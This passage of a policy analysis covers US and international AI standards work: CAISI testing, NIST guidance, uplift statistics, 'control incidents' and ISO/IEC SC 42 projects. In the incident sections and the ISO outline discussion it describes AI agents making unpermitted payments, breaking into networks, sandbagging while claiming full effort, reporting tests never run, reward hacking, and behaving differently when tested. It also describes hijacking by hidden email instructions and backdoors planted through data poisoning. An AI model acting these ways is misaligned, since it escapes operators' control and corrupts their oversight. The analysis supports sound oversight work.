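The centre's work on agent hijacking predates the change of language from safety to security. According to CAISI, the centre had earlier tested an Anthropic model from October 2024 in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel. Agent hijacking involves an attacker, so it suited the new mandate without any change.

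### American models before release

CAISI also tests American models before release, but outsiders learn little about the results. Its agreements with five developers are voluntary, as are the pre-release security reviews under the June 2026 executive order. A company that expects a bad result could therefore decline testing or release the model anyway.

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of a model. NIST's list has no comparable evaluation of an American model since the US institute became CAISI. The closest items are a 2025 notice about collaboration with leading American developers and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during federal procurement. It is unclear from the published record whether CAISI is finding serious problems and getting companies to fix them in private, or finding very little.

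But the reports on Chinese models contain some evidence that the arrangements give CAISI useful access. To measure hacking ability for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so the developers must have provided them or given permission. The results are also, in effect, a published test of American frontier risk. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score. CAISI emphasised the Chinese lag, but a reader worried about hacking could take the score as a warning about Anthropic's model as well as a sign of American leadership.

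This one-sidedness follows from the Action Plan, in which the White House told CAISI to publish its research on Chinese models but to evaluate American systems in partnership with their developers. It is a problem for standards work, because foreign delegates in SC 42 who see six critical evaluations of Chinese models and none of American ones may doubt the tests, even where the methods are good.

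### The guidance on misuse and evaluation

NIST's guidance has become more general. The first document in its AI 800 series, NIST AI 800-1, deals directly with a frontier risk, advising developers on how to manage the risk that people will misuse their most capable models. The AI Safety Institute released the second public draft in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, and NIST has not listed a final version since.

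The later documents in the series are about methods. NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comments until 31 March 2026, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that evaluators are only beginning to develop consistent practices that make results valid, transparent and reproducible. CAISI's dispute with DeepSeek over V4 Pro shows why consistency matters, since two evaluators using different benchmarks estimated the model's lag at two months and eight months.

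NIST AI 800-3, which deals with statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, according to ExecutiveGov. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is an estimate of how it would do on similar questions. In an invented example, a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. An evaluator who ignores this uncertainty might announce that one model is more dangerous than another when the difference in their scores comes from the choice of questions.

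NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after deployment, drawing on workshops and a literature review. In July 2026, NIST also started an evaluation platform that grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

NIST has not finished the only document in the series with guidance for developers on managing a particular kind of danger. This could reflect the change of administration, since the draft came from an institute whose purpose was safety. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, though, because misuse of AI by hostile people is also central to the new security agenda. NIST may have preferred to publish methods that nobody could call burdensome.

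NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026 classifies hijacking and other attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Comments on the draft close on 18 December.

### Measuring uplift

In November 2026, NIST published a draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how much a model helps the person using it. *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) is open for comments until 22 February 2027. CAISI's published evaluations have mostly measured what a model can do or will say, rather than uplift.

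A simple uplift study randomly divides volunteers into two groups and gives only one of them the model. In an invented example, 20% of the unaided group and 35% of the group with the model finish a laboratory task. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the success rate is 1.75 times as high. If the model raises success on a harder task from 1% to 5%, the uplift is only 4 percentage points, but the success rate is five times as high.

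| Invented task | Unaided | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 1.75 | 150 |
| Harder task | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 40 |

The model is more worrying on the easier task when measured by the difference in success rates, but more worrying on the harder task when measured by the ratio. A company that acts on any uplift above ten points would add safeguards only for the easier task, while a company that acts when success more than doubles would add them only for the harder one. Both measures are valid, since the difference shows how many more people succeed and the ratio shows how much the model changes each person's chance of success. How much either matters depends on the harm that a success makes possible. Forty more people able to make a dangerous pathogen would be far worse than 150 more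 able to grow harmless bacteria.

The measures diverge more when a project has several steps. If someone has to complete three independent steps, each with the 20% and 35% chances above, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.8% to 4.3%. The difference shrinks to 3.5 points, while the ratio grows to 5.4. A developer could present the same model as nearly harmless or as alarming by choosing the measure and the number of steps. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio cannot be calculated.

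Small studies make the choice even harder. With 40 people in each group, success rates of 20% and 35% could reflect anything from a slight reduction in success to a gain of about 34 percentage points. With 200 in each group, the plausible range narrows to a gain of 6 to 24 points. But recruiting 400 people for laboratory work is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released another model before the study ends.

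Evaluators also have to decide what "unaided" means. If the comparison group can use a search engine and GLM-5.3, a new American model may add very little, even though people with either model do much better than people with neither. That comparison is a fair way to judge whether one more release makes things worse, but it understates how dangerous AI has become, because each new model would look harmless next to the last one.

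## What happened to loss of control as a subject of US guidance?

An uplift study measures how much a model helps someone do harm, so it cannot detect whether a model would cause harm on its own. Loss of control is the hardest of the main frontier risks to describe as a security problem, because it can happen without an attacker. The US government neglected it in guidance for developers even when it still talked about safety. In October 2026, three agencies published advice on loss of control, based on the government's existing advice about cyberattacks.

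### Two drafts on misuse

President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which it described as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of the risk were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

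The AI Safety Institute then narrowed the subject in NIST AI 800-1, its guidance for developers. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), quotes the whole definition but covers only deliberate misuse. It lists models that "aid deception and obfuscation" among possible misuses. The draft thus treats the order's third example as something a malicious person might do with a model, although the order's wording also fits a model that deceives its own operators.

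The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) omitted even that item from its list. In a footnote, the institute added that the guidance did not cover "accidental AI harms to public safety". It referred readers to the AI Risk Management Framework and similar documents for other risks. This draft also predates Trump's return to office, so the new administration did not cause the omission.

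The institute may have started with misuse because it is the easier subject. A developer can list the kinds of people who might misuse a model and work out what each would want from it, but has no comparable list for a model that misbehaves on its own. Some readers expected guidance on that second problem to follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit in Berkeley, told the institute that it looked forward to guidance on "accident and misalignment risks". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. MIRI also warned that these risks can combine with misuse, because a malicious person may run a powerful model carelessly. The later documents in the series cover benchmarks, statistics and monitoring, and do not provide the guidance MIRI hoped for.

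In March 2025 another non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology, tried to fit the subject into the existing draft. IST (2025) described agents that gradually depart from their intended task and perhaps collude with other agents. It suggested covering them under the objective "Monitor and respond to misuse". But an agent that departs from its task on its own is not being misused. IST probably chose that objective because the draft had no better place for the problem.

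### The item missing from Lutnick's list

The institute's testing instructions covered a wider range of risks than its guidance did. In October 2024 Biden told it to lead voluntary tests of frontier models for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", among others. He also wanted the tests to assess whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously.

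Eight months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed the first three items on Biden's list, in the same order, as examples of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI, and left out the fourth. Someone appears to have shortened the older list, although Lutnick did not explain the choice.

System autonomy was the item on the list closest to loss of control, though the two are different, since a model that can work alone for a week may still do exactly what its operators want. Without that item, CAISI's staff had no explicit instruction to test for anything similar. The change of administration therefore seems to have affected testing more than guidance, which had already left out loss of control. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 restored part of the subject by calling for research on AI control systems.

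### The workshop of May 2026

NIST could also approach loss of control through the Action Plan's instruction on incident response. In the invitation to its workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". The speakers came from Amazon Web Services, Google, the security company CrowdStrike and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others.

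In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and harm from misuse or malfunction. Raunak works at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at CAISI. Their examples of malfunction went well beyond security and included false statements by a model, encouragement of a user's delusions, and "reward hacking and specification gaming". In the last two, a system earns a high score or satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way its makers did not intend. This is a common way for a model to acquire unwanted behaviour in training, so NIST's staff were at least discussing one of the causes of loss of control.

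They planned one project to update cybersecurity practices to deal with attacks on AI, and another to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where national security or public safety was at stake.

Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, divided the field into accidents, security incidents and misuse. McGregor argued that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has safeguards, because a company has suffered a security incident if someone gets its model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. That argument helps explain why work on biological and chemical misuse continued so easily after the language changed from safety to security. It doesn't cover accidents, because nobody involved is trying to defeat a safeguard.

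NIST announced IR 8621, its report on the workshop, on 2 November. The report records participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparation and the division of responsibilities, and is not a standard or a set of instructions. NIST plans to revise its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, companies that deploy AI, and users.

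### Actions that nobody instructed

By then the government had already published its advice on agents, which CAISI, under its third name, wrote with the National Security Agency's (NSA) Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

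The three agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and so breaching limits on its task or on human oversight of it. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information, a control incident originates with the AI system itself.

An agent can cause both at once, for example by breaking into another organisation's computers without being told to. The hypothetical cases below show how the definitions differ.

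| Invented case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger hides instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it sends out customer files | No, because an attacker directed the agent | Yes |
| An agent booking a conference room makes a large payment that it had no permission to make | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent testing its own company's software enters another company's network uninvited | Yes | Yes |
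| A user asks a model for help with a poison, and the model complies | No, because the user asked for it | Not necessarily |

Two of the three authors are security agencies, yet they defined the category as cases with no attacker. If an agent obeys hidden instructions or someone has planted a backdoor in its model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. CAISI's published tests of agent hijacking therefore concern a different problem, even though the agent's behaviour might look much the same.

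"Control incident" is broader than "loss of control" as a frontier risk. If operators notice the payment in the table at once and cancel it, they never lost control in any serious sense, but they have still had a control incident. An agent can also breach implicit limits, so the operator need not have foreseen the behaviour and written a rule against it. The agencies add a category for near-misses, in which no control incident happened but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

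The definition depends heavily on the word "significant". The agencies want each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may record an unauthorised payment as a control incident while another dismisses it as a software fault. The government could then learn little from their reports about which company's agents behave worse.

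### What the security agencies add

CAISI is a small office in a measurement agency. The NSA and CISA have more influence with the people who protect computer systems, and companies are used to hearing from them about attacks. Their names also make the subject easier to defend inside an administration that dismisses "speculative risks", because it is harder to call a danger speculative when the NSA is telling companies how to prepare for it.

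The existing cybersecurity vocabulary also helps. NIST (2025) finished revising its recommendations on cybersecurity incidents in April 2025, and the October practices refer to them throughout. The practices have five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. A security team that already rehearses for break-ins can add a misbehaving agent to its exercises without first settling whether a model has goals.

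Reports could eventually change what CAISI is able to study. The agencies recommend both notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguished the purposes of the two in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides it presented at the May workshop. A report is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps developers, researchers and governments learn from each other. Either would supply real cases, and a danger with a record of real cases is "demonstrable" in Lutnick's sense. But the practices are voluntary, and companies have an obvious reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet.

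### What an incident can miss

An incident begins when someone notices something an agent has done, but the cause may lie months earlier, in training that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Investigators may well trace an incident to its cause, and one of the ten practices is to collect and analyse evidence. But a company can identify an event that meets the definition of a control incident, stop the agent and report what happened without finding out why the model behaved as it did. It might then repeat the mistake when it trains the next model.

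Developers use a term that refers more directly to the cause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes investigating "misalignment incidents", which suggests that the model's aims or habits differ from what the developer intended. The government's term, "control incident", describes only what the agent did and which limits it breached. This makes it easier to apply, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims, and two investigators who disagree about why an agent made a payment can still agree that it had no permission to. Under the government's term, however, a model with the wrong aims does not count as an incident while it behaves well.

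Failures to act are harder to classify. Suppose an agent deliberately does poor work on a task and says that it did its best. It has misled its operators, which undermines their oversight, but it may not have taken any "significant" action or exceeded any permission. A model that reports the results of software tests it never ran raises the same difficulty. Both cases could be included or excluded, depending on how strictly one reads the wording.

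Incident response also assumes that operators can recover, improve their precautions and resume work. In the worst kind of loss of control they can't, and practising for small incidents may not prepare them for it. Such practice could still prevent some large incidents, much as airlines learn from near-misses. Because the agencies chose to cover training and evaluation, companies could start learning before they release a model. The airline analogy is weaker if a more capable model fails in ways that earlier incidents did not suggest.

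### Has it gone to an international body?

There is no clear evidence that the United States has offered its definition of a control incident, or the practices built on it, to an international standards body. NIST hoped that the May workshop would support "national and global alignment", but the plans it listed when it announced IR 8621 did not include a submission to such a body. This is only weak evidence that no submission has been made, since committee papers are mostly private and the October guidance is only weeks old.

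The American agencies have partners who might take up the idea. In May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The October practices have only American authors. A joint edition with the same partners would spread the definition to four more countries, though it still would not be a standard.

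Britain has described a route to standards. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute named CAISI among the technical authorities it had worked with. It planned to work with companies on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", without trying to impose requirements on them. This resembles the American approach in October, and the two institutes have already published tests together, but the British plan does not commit the United States to anything.

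SC 42's draft format for incident reports defines an AI incident by actual or possible harm, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, which the draft's editor, Garris, presented at the May workshop. An agent that exceeds its permissions in a sealed test, where it can't hurt anyone, might therefore count as a control incident in Washington but not as an incident under the international format.

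## What do US experts promote in the ISO/IEC committees?

NIST's March 2026 presentation on AI standards includes a list of international AI projects to which the agency contributes. The incident format that Garris edits is one of the fifteen entries. Fourteen entries belong to SC 42 or to working groups that it shares with other committees. The other, on the security of AI systems, belongs to SC 27.

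Ten of the entries on the list cover subjects such as terminology, software quality, synthetic data, performance metrics, and teamwork between people and machines. The other five cover incident reports, testing, reliability, the risks of generative AI, and security. No title mentions weapons, hacking or loss of control, but if NIST is raising frontier risks in ISO/IEC, it is most likely doing so in these five.

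The list covers only NIST's contributions. It leaves out whatever American companies and other members of INCITS/AI, which prepares the US positions, contribute on their own. It also does not show what NIST wanted from each project, because trying to delete a clause counts as contributing just as much as writing one does.

| Project | Subject | Stage | Who leads it | Did work begin before 2025? |
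|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25870 | Data for reports of AI incidents | Preparation; due in October 2027 | An American editor | Yes, in 2023, outside ISO/IEC |
| 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published in November 2025 | South Korea | Yes |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming | Preparation | South Korea | Unclear; registered in April 2025 |
| 42119-8 | Testing of text-based generative AI | Preparation | Singapore proposed it | Apparently not |
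| 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Committee | An employee of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company | Yes, in 2024 |
| 25570 | Reliability | Not on NIST's list | Not on NIST's list | Probably |
| 27090 | Security of AI systems | Published in October 2026 | Not on NIST's list | Yes, in 2022 |

The date American work began is clear only for 25870. The other dates are those of the projects themselves, because NIST does not say when its staff joined them.

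No American company is among the known leaders, but SC 42 has dozens of other standards, and American companies may well lead some of them. INCITS also has a project on frontier AI that is not on NIST's list.

### A form for reporting incidents

NIST says it is the editor of 25870 and claims that role for no other project on the list. An editor turns a working group's decisions into text, and so has some influence over the wording but no right to overrule the group. Garris has a NIST email address, but NIST listed Garris at its May 2026 workshop as an adviser at MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government.

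The idea of a common way to report AI incidents dates from 2023, when an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, began work on it. NIST co-led the group with the European Commission and a Slovenian research institute, according to *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a notice from BSI, the British standards body. More than 60 experts took part, and the partnership's 44 countries approved the result.

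The OECD presented the framework to SC 42 in spring 2025 and asked for an international standard based on it. The project began on 6 July 2025. Seventeen days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it criticized AI governance efforts in bodies such as the OECD. NIST still presented the editorship as one of its contributions in March 2026, so the administration's criticism evidently did not stop Americans from helping to turn an OECD framework into a standard.

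The proposal's supporters feared that each government would create its own reporting form. A company with customers in ten countries might then have to describe the same failure in ten ways, and the reports would be hard to combine. The OECD's framework has 29 data elements, or items of information about an incident. By May 2026 the ISO/IEC draft had 36, and the largest category described the harm. Garris wants the draft to remain compatible with the OECD's framework.

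The draft does not specify when a company must report an incident, who has to report it or who should receive the report. If an AI agent transferred a customer's money without permission, the format would give the bank a standard way to describe the agent, the event and the loss, but the bank could still keep the report to itself. A government could support such a standard whether it opposes regulation or plans to make reporting compulsory, so American support for 25870 is poor evidence of how much Americans want to learn about frontier incidents.

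*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, separates accidents from incidents caused by attackers and warns that the framework lacks information useful for cybersecurity. The security community might refuse to adopt it for that reason. The drafters have since compared their text with the main public catalogue of software flaws and a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI. They have also examined reporting systems for medical devices and dangerous consumer products, the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. If the comparison with the catalogues leads to better fields for cyberattacks, the drafters will have added security to the format without dropping accidents.

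### Testing and red teaming

South Korea and Singapore have led the work on testing. NIST contributes to the 42119 series, including two parts on red teaming, in which people or software try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

ISO has already published Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), which applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose tests based on the risks of the particular system. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, says the document took more than five years of work, so the Koreans started long before the US government changed its language from safety to security.

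ETRI also proposed and edits Part 7, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. ISO/IEC registered it in April 2025 as guidance on red teaming for every type of AI system. It is meant to cover how testers identify risks and routes of attack, plan their work and report what they find. A tester could use that method to check whether a model helps make a nerve agent or ignores an order to stop. The scope neither mentions nor excludes these uses.

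Singapore proposed Part 8, which is narrower. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. SC 42 was to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies.

The proposal for Part 8 keeps the vocabulary of AI safety, which the US government has given up. BSI's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* limits the proposal to "AI safety red teaming", in which testers type prompts. It excludes wider cybersecurity testing, data poisoning and attempts to reconstruct training data from a finished model. It also cites joint tests from November 2024 and February 2025 as examples of good practice. These were run by the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States had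 founded. NIST was thus helping with a safety test modelled partly on that network's work, after its own institute had dropped the word "safety".

However, Part 8 would cover few frontier risks. The proposal's examples are hallucination (false statements presented as fact), toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Testers may also look for "potential for misuse", which could include weapons. But the document covers only systems that take and return text, so it would be a poor fit for CAISI's hijacking tests, which involve agents.

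Part 8 would also leave numerical details, such as the minimum number of prompts, to whoever runs the test. That makes the standard easier to agree on but the results harder to compare. Two laboratories could both follow Part 8 and still disagree as widely as CAISI and DeepSeek did over V4 Pro.

American work on frontier risks would fit well in the 42119 series. CAISI has run more public tests of hacking and hijacking than most governments in SC 42, and it has drafts on benchmarks and uplift that other countries could use. There is no public sign that it has offered any of this material for Parts 7 or 8.

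### Reliability and security

Project 25570 covers reliability, which means that a system keeps doing what it should, for as long as it should, under the conditions its makers intended. A diagnostic system that becomes less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners is unreliable, even though nobody has attacked it. The project therefore belongs to AI safety. It probably dates from before the change of administration, because its number is only two higher than 25568, which was already assigned by October 2024.

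A reliability standard might help with loss of control, but only partly. A test could show that an agent respects its spending limit in 9,990 of 10,000 trials, which is useful to a bank. But if the agent respects the limit whenever it recognises a test, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

SC 27's standard is the only document in the group devoted to security. ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), numbered 27090, came out on 14 October 2026. Work on it began in 2022, according to *AI security standard 27090* on the specialist blog ISO27001security. That was about three years before Vance's speech, so the speech doesn't explain its publication.

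The abstract in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* mentions data poisoning and model theft. Both threats can contribute to frontier risks. An attacker who corrupts training data may plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger. A thief who copies a powerful model can use it without the developer's safeguards.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems, whereas CAISI's evaluations have mostly concerned attacks that people carry out with AI. A company could follow the standard perfectly and still have a model that is extremely good at hacking banks. US officials use "AI security" for both problems, so progress on one can easily be mistaken for progress on the other.

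### Who is behind the guidance on generative AI?

Project 25568 has the most to offer on frontier risks, and China claims credit for it. In November 2026 China's market regulator, which is responsible for standards, called it the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China developed the guidance with several countries in response to dangers such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

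At the same press conference, the regulator said China had led 78 international AI standards, 29 on general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. It also said China had nearly 400 registered experts in ISO/IEC work on AI (王 and 曹, 2026, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*). In SC 42, China had 155 registrations and someone in every working group.

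The 78 include projects still under way, and many of the sectoral ones probably sit outside SC 42. A person who joins three working groups may count as three of the 155 registrations. The United States has published no equivalent total, so these figures cannot show which country has more influence. China has one vote in SC 42, like every other voting member, but 155 registrations give its experts many chances to write the first draft of a paragraph.

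Committee papers confirm that China started 25568. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) contains the original proposal form, dated 8 April 2024, which lists China's standards administration as the proposer and Qing An, of Alibaba, as project leader. By October, when ISO/IEC (2024) put the project to a vote, the form listed SC 42 itself as the proposer and an ANSI employee as the contact. Qing An was still project leader, and ANSI was named because it runs the secretariat, but someone who saw only the later form might take the project for an American initiative.

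The vote closed on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 12 February, the day after the Paris summit ended.

### What each side wanted

The Chinese proposers argued that neither ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk management nor its standard for AI management systems dealt specifically with generative AI or settled who should handle which risk. The new document would set objectives for generative AI, list the sources of risk from design to daily use, help organisations judge how likely and how serious each risk was, and recommend controls.

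They named frontier risks from the beginning. The April proposal warns that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users cause harm without special training, and gives malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as examples. An outline from June 2024 sets the objective that the knowledge a system generates pose no "catastrophic threat". It also warns that generative AI can already find flaws in computer systems and write code to exploit them.

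The same outline covers loss of control and states that organisations should "avoid uncontrollable model autonomy". One example is a model that learns to act differently under human supervision to earn higher rewards in training. Another is a model that changes its own future inputs and exploits the change, much as a video service might gradually make its viewers' tastes easier to predict. The outline attributes the first problem partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. At about this time, the US AI Safety Institute was finishing its first draft on misuse, which did not cover loss of control, so a Chinese-led outline for an international standard was ahead of American guidance on this subject.

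Some of the outline still appears to come from American sources. It refers to "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" and to "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems, and NIST had used both expressions that April in its draft profile on generative AI. The drafters probably borrowed them, although an American expert might have suggested them in the working group. Either way, NIST's wording seems to have reached a Chinese-led project within two months, without a vote or a diplomatic campaign. China's April proposal, however, mentioned chemical and biological knowledge slightly before NIST's draft did.

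Americans seem likely to object to other passages too. The outline says that generated content should "align with mainstream social values", which in China could easily include the Communist Party's view of Taiwan. Given the Trump administration's campaign against ideological bias and party propaganda in AI, it would be surprising if NIST's staff accepted that sentence. The fairness section, which raises concerns about biased content and unequal benefits, also resembles language that NIST removed from its own consortium's terms.

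Chinese and American developers can share commercial interests. According to the outline, it is hard to control malicious users through the model itself, so the companies that run platforms and services must help, and it would be unreasonable to hold any single party responsible. This position would suit Alibaba, which gives away the weights of many of its models and cannot supervise the people who download them, and it would equally suit an American developer that does the same.

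NIST's requests are not public. Its presentation lists combating "adversaries' growing influence" as one aim of its standards work, which would be a good reason to join a Chinese-led project, since NIST can't amend the text without taking part. It may also have wanted to keep the guidance consistent with its own risk framework, or have thought the subject important. Any of these motives would lead NIST to take part, but only the last would give it a particular reason to defend the passages on weapons and autonomy.

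The strongest evidence for continuity is that NIST still listed project 25568 in March 2026. Its staff could easily have justified leaving, because the project came from China, dealt with fairness and social values, and had "risk" in its title, and the White House had spent a year criticising such things.

Much of the document was also still open to influence. In the June 2024 outline, all the headings on risk analysis, treatment and control fit on about two pages, so those parts can have contained little text. Experts have had to write most of the practical advice since the change of administration. ISO/IEC moved the document to the committee stage on 8 May 2026, almost nine months later than the proposers had planned. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether "uncontrollable model autonomy" is still in the draft. In November, China's regulator mentioned only deepfakes and poisoning,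 which may mean that the draft has changed, or only that officials preferred familiar examples.

The guidance will also have limited authority once published, because the proposers asked for a Technical Specification, which ISO uses for subjects not ready for a full international standard.

### What NIST thinks is ready

NIST sorts possible subjects for AI standards into three tiers, which it drew up with companies and other interested groups.

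| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; methods and metrics for testing; security and privacy; transparency between the organisations that build and use AI |
| Needed, but the science must mature | Energy use; datasets for testing; conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard |
| Needed, but with a great deal of basic work still to do | Interpretability; explainability; the design of human-AI interaction for decision-making |

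The tiers rank methods and properties rather than dangers, so they don't list biological weapons or loss of control. Security has an advantage because it is listed in the top tier. Loss of control has to be covered under another heading, and testing is the most promising one because evaluators can check whether an agent obeys a stop command without knowing why it does. A standard that required developers to show a model's goals would depend on interpretability, which is in the lowest tier.

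NIST does not strictly follow the tiers when choosing what to work on. It contributes to an SC 42 project on conformity assessment, a middle-tier subject, and to one on human-machine teamwork, which is close to a subject in the lowest tier. Its staff can therefore work on a standard that other countries have already begun, even if the subject ranks low.

### Zero Drafts, step by step

NIST chooses the subjects of its Zero Drafts, so they are better evidence of its preferences than its comments on other people's projects. People involved in standards had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some documents as soon as possible, and that the work needed a much wider range of experts. These demands conflict, because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST therefore does much of the consulting before the formal process begins.

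1. NIST selects a topic and refines it.
2. It releases a concept note or an outline.
3. It releases a full draft.
4. It submits the text to a standards body, through that body's normal procedures, at an advanced stage.

NIST collects opinions during the process by email, at listening sessions that outside groups organise, and from its consortium and the federal working group on AI standards. Email lets a small company comment on an outline even if it can't send someone to a week of SC 42 meetings in Singapore. After the fourth step, other countries' experts can rewrite the text freely, but they start from NIST's structure and definitions.

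NIST offered four topics and took up two: testing and evaluation, and public documentation of AI models and datasets. The other two were technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, and concepts and terms for the parts of an AI system and the organisations involved. In March 2026 NIST was still turning its outlines into full drafts, so neither text had completed the third step.

Synthetic content was the only topic that referred to a specific kind of harm, and NIST did not choose it. The topics NIST chose are general. Documentation of a model could include the results of tests for hacking or biological misuse, or it could cover only the sources of the training data and the languages the model supports. A standard on testing could be equally useful for a frontier model and for a system that sorts apples.

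The testing draft will also compete with other work. South Korea's overview of AI testing is already on sale, and Korean and Singaporean experts are working on the parts about red teaming. If NIST takes its draft to SC 42, the committee will have to decide how the two approaches fit together. NIST could also choose another standards body, where it might face less competition.

### Standards for agents

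CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Kratsios publicised in New Delhi, is entirely the administration's own project. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, reports in *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) that NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026 to develop industry-wide standards, encourage adoption and reduce developers' compliance costs. According to FDD, NIST also wants standards it can adapt for international technical bodies.

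FDD describes the ISO/IEC committees as forums that Chinese entities often dominate. That is an exaggeration for SC 42, which has an American chair and secretariat.

The initiative began mainly by gathering information. In January, NIST had asked companies and researchers how to protect agents from manipulation and hostile use, with replies due in March. Its Information Technology Laboratory was preparing draft guidance on how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission to act. CAISI planned to meet in April with people from education, healthcare and finance to learn what stopped them from using agents. These steps are all domestic, and there is no public record of a submission to ISO/IEC or another international body under the initiative. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, published in November, may be the closest thing to a text suitable for international use.

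American companies have meanwhile written their own protocols for agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects a model to outside data and tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol lets agents exchange information about their identities, abilities and aims. Digital Watch reports that a White House adviser compared such protocols to the open standards behind the internet, which served the whole world and made Silicon Valley rich. NIST notes that technical protocols for agents sometimes come from outside the formal standards bodies. Much of the American effort on agents may therefore bypass ISO/IEC and not appear among SC 42's projects.

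The choice of venue affects which risks get attention. Engineers write a protocol so that products work together, and they think about security because a hijacked agent is bad for business. They may include permission limits, but they need not consider what happens if an agent tries to get around those limits. People writing an SC 42 guide on risk have a reason to ask what an agent might do that nobody wants.

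### Cybersecurity for export

Early in 2026, Alexandra Seymour, of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, told a conference in Washington that the administration would use diplomacy "to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms". CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan does not explicitly mention this goal. Seymour's statement is more specific than the plan's general instruction to advocate American approaches, and it clearly favors security over other subjects.

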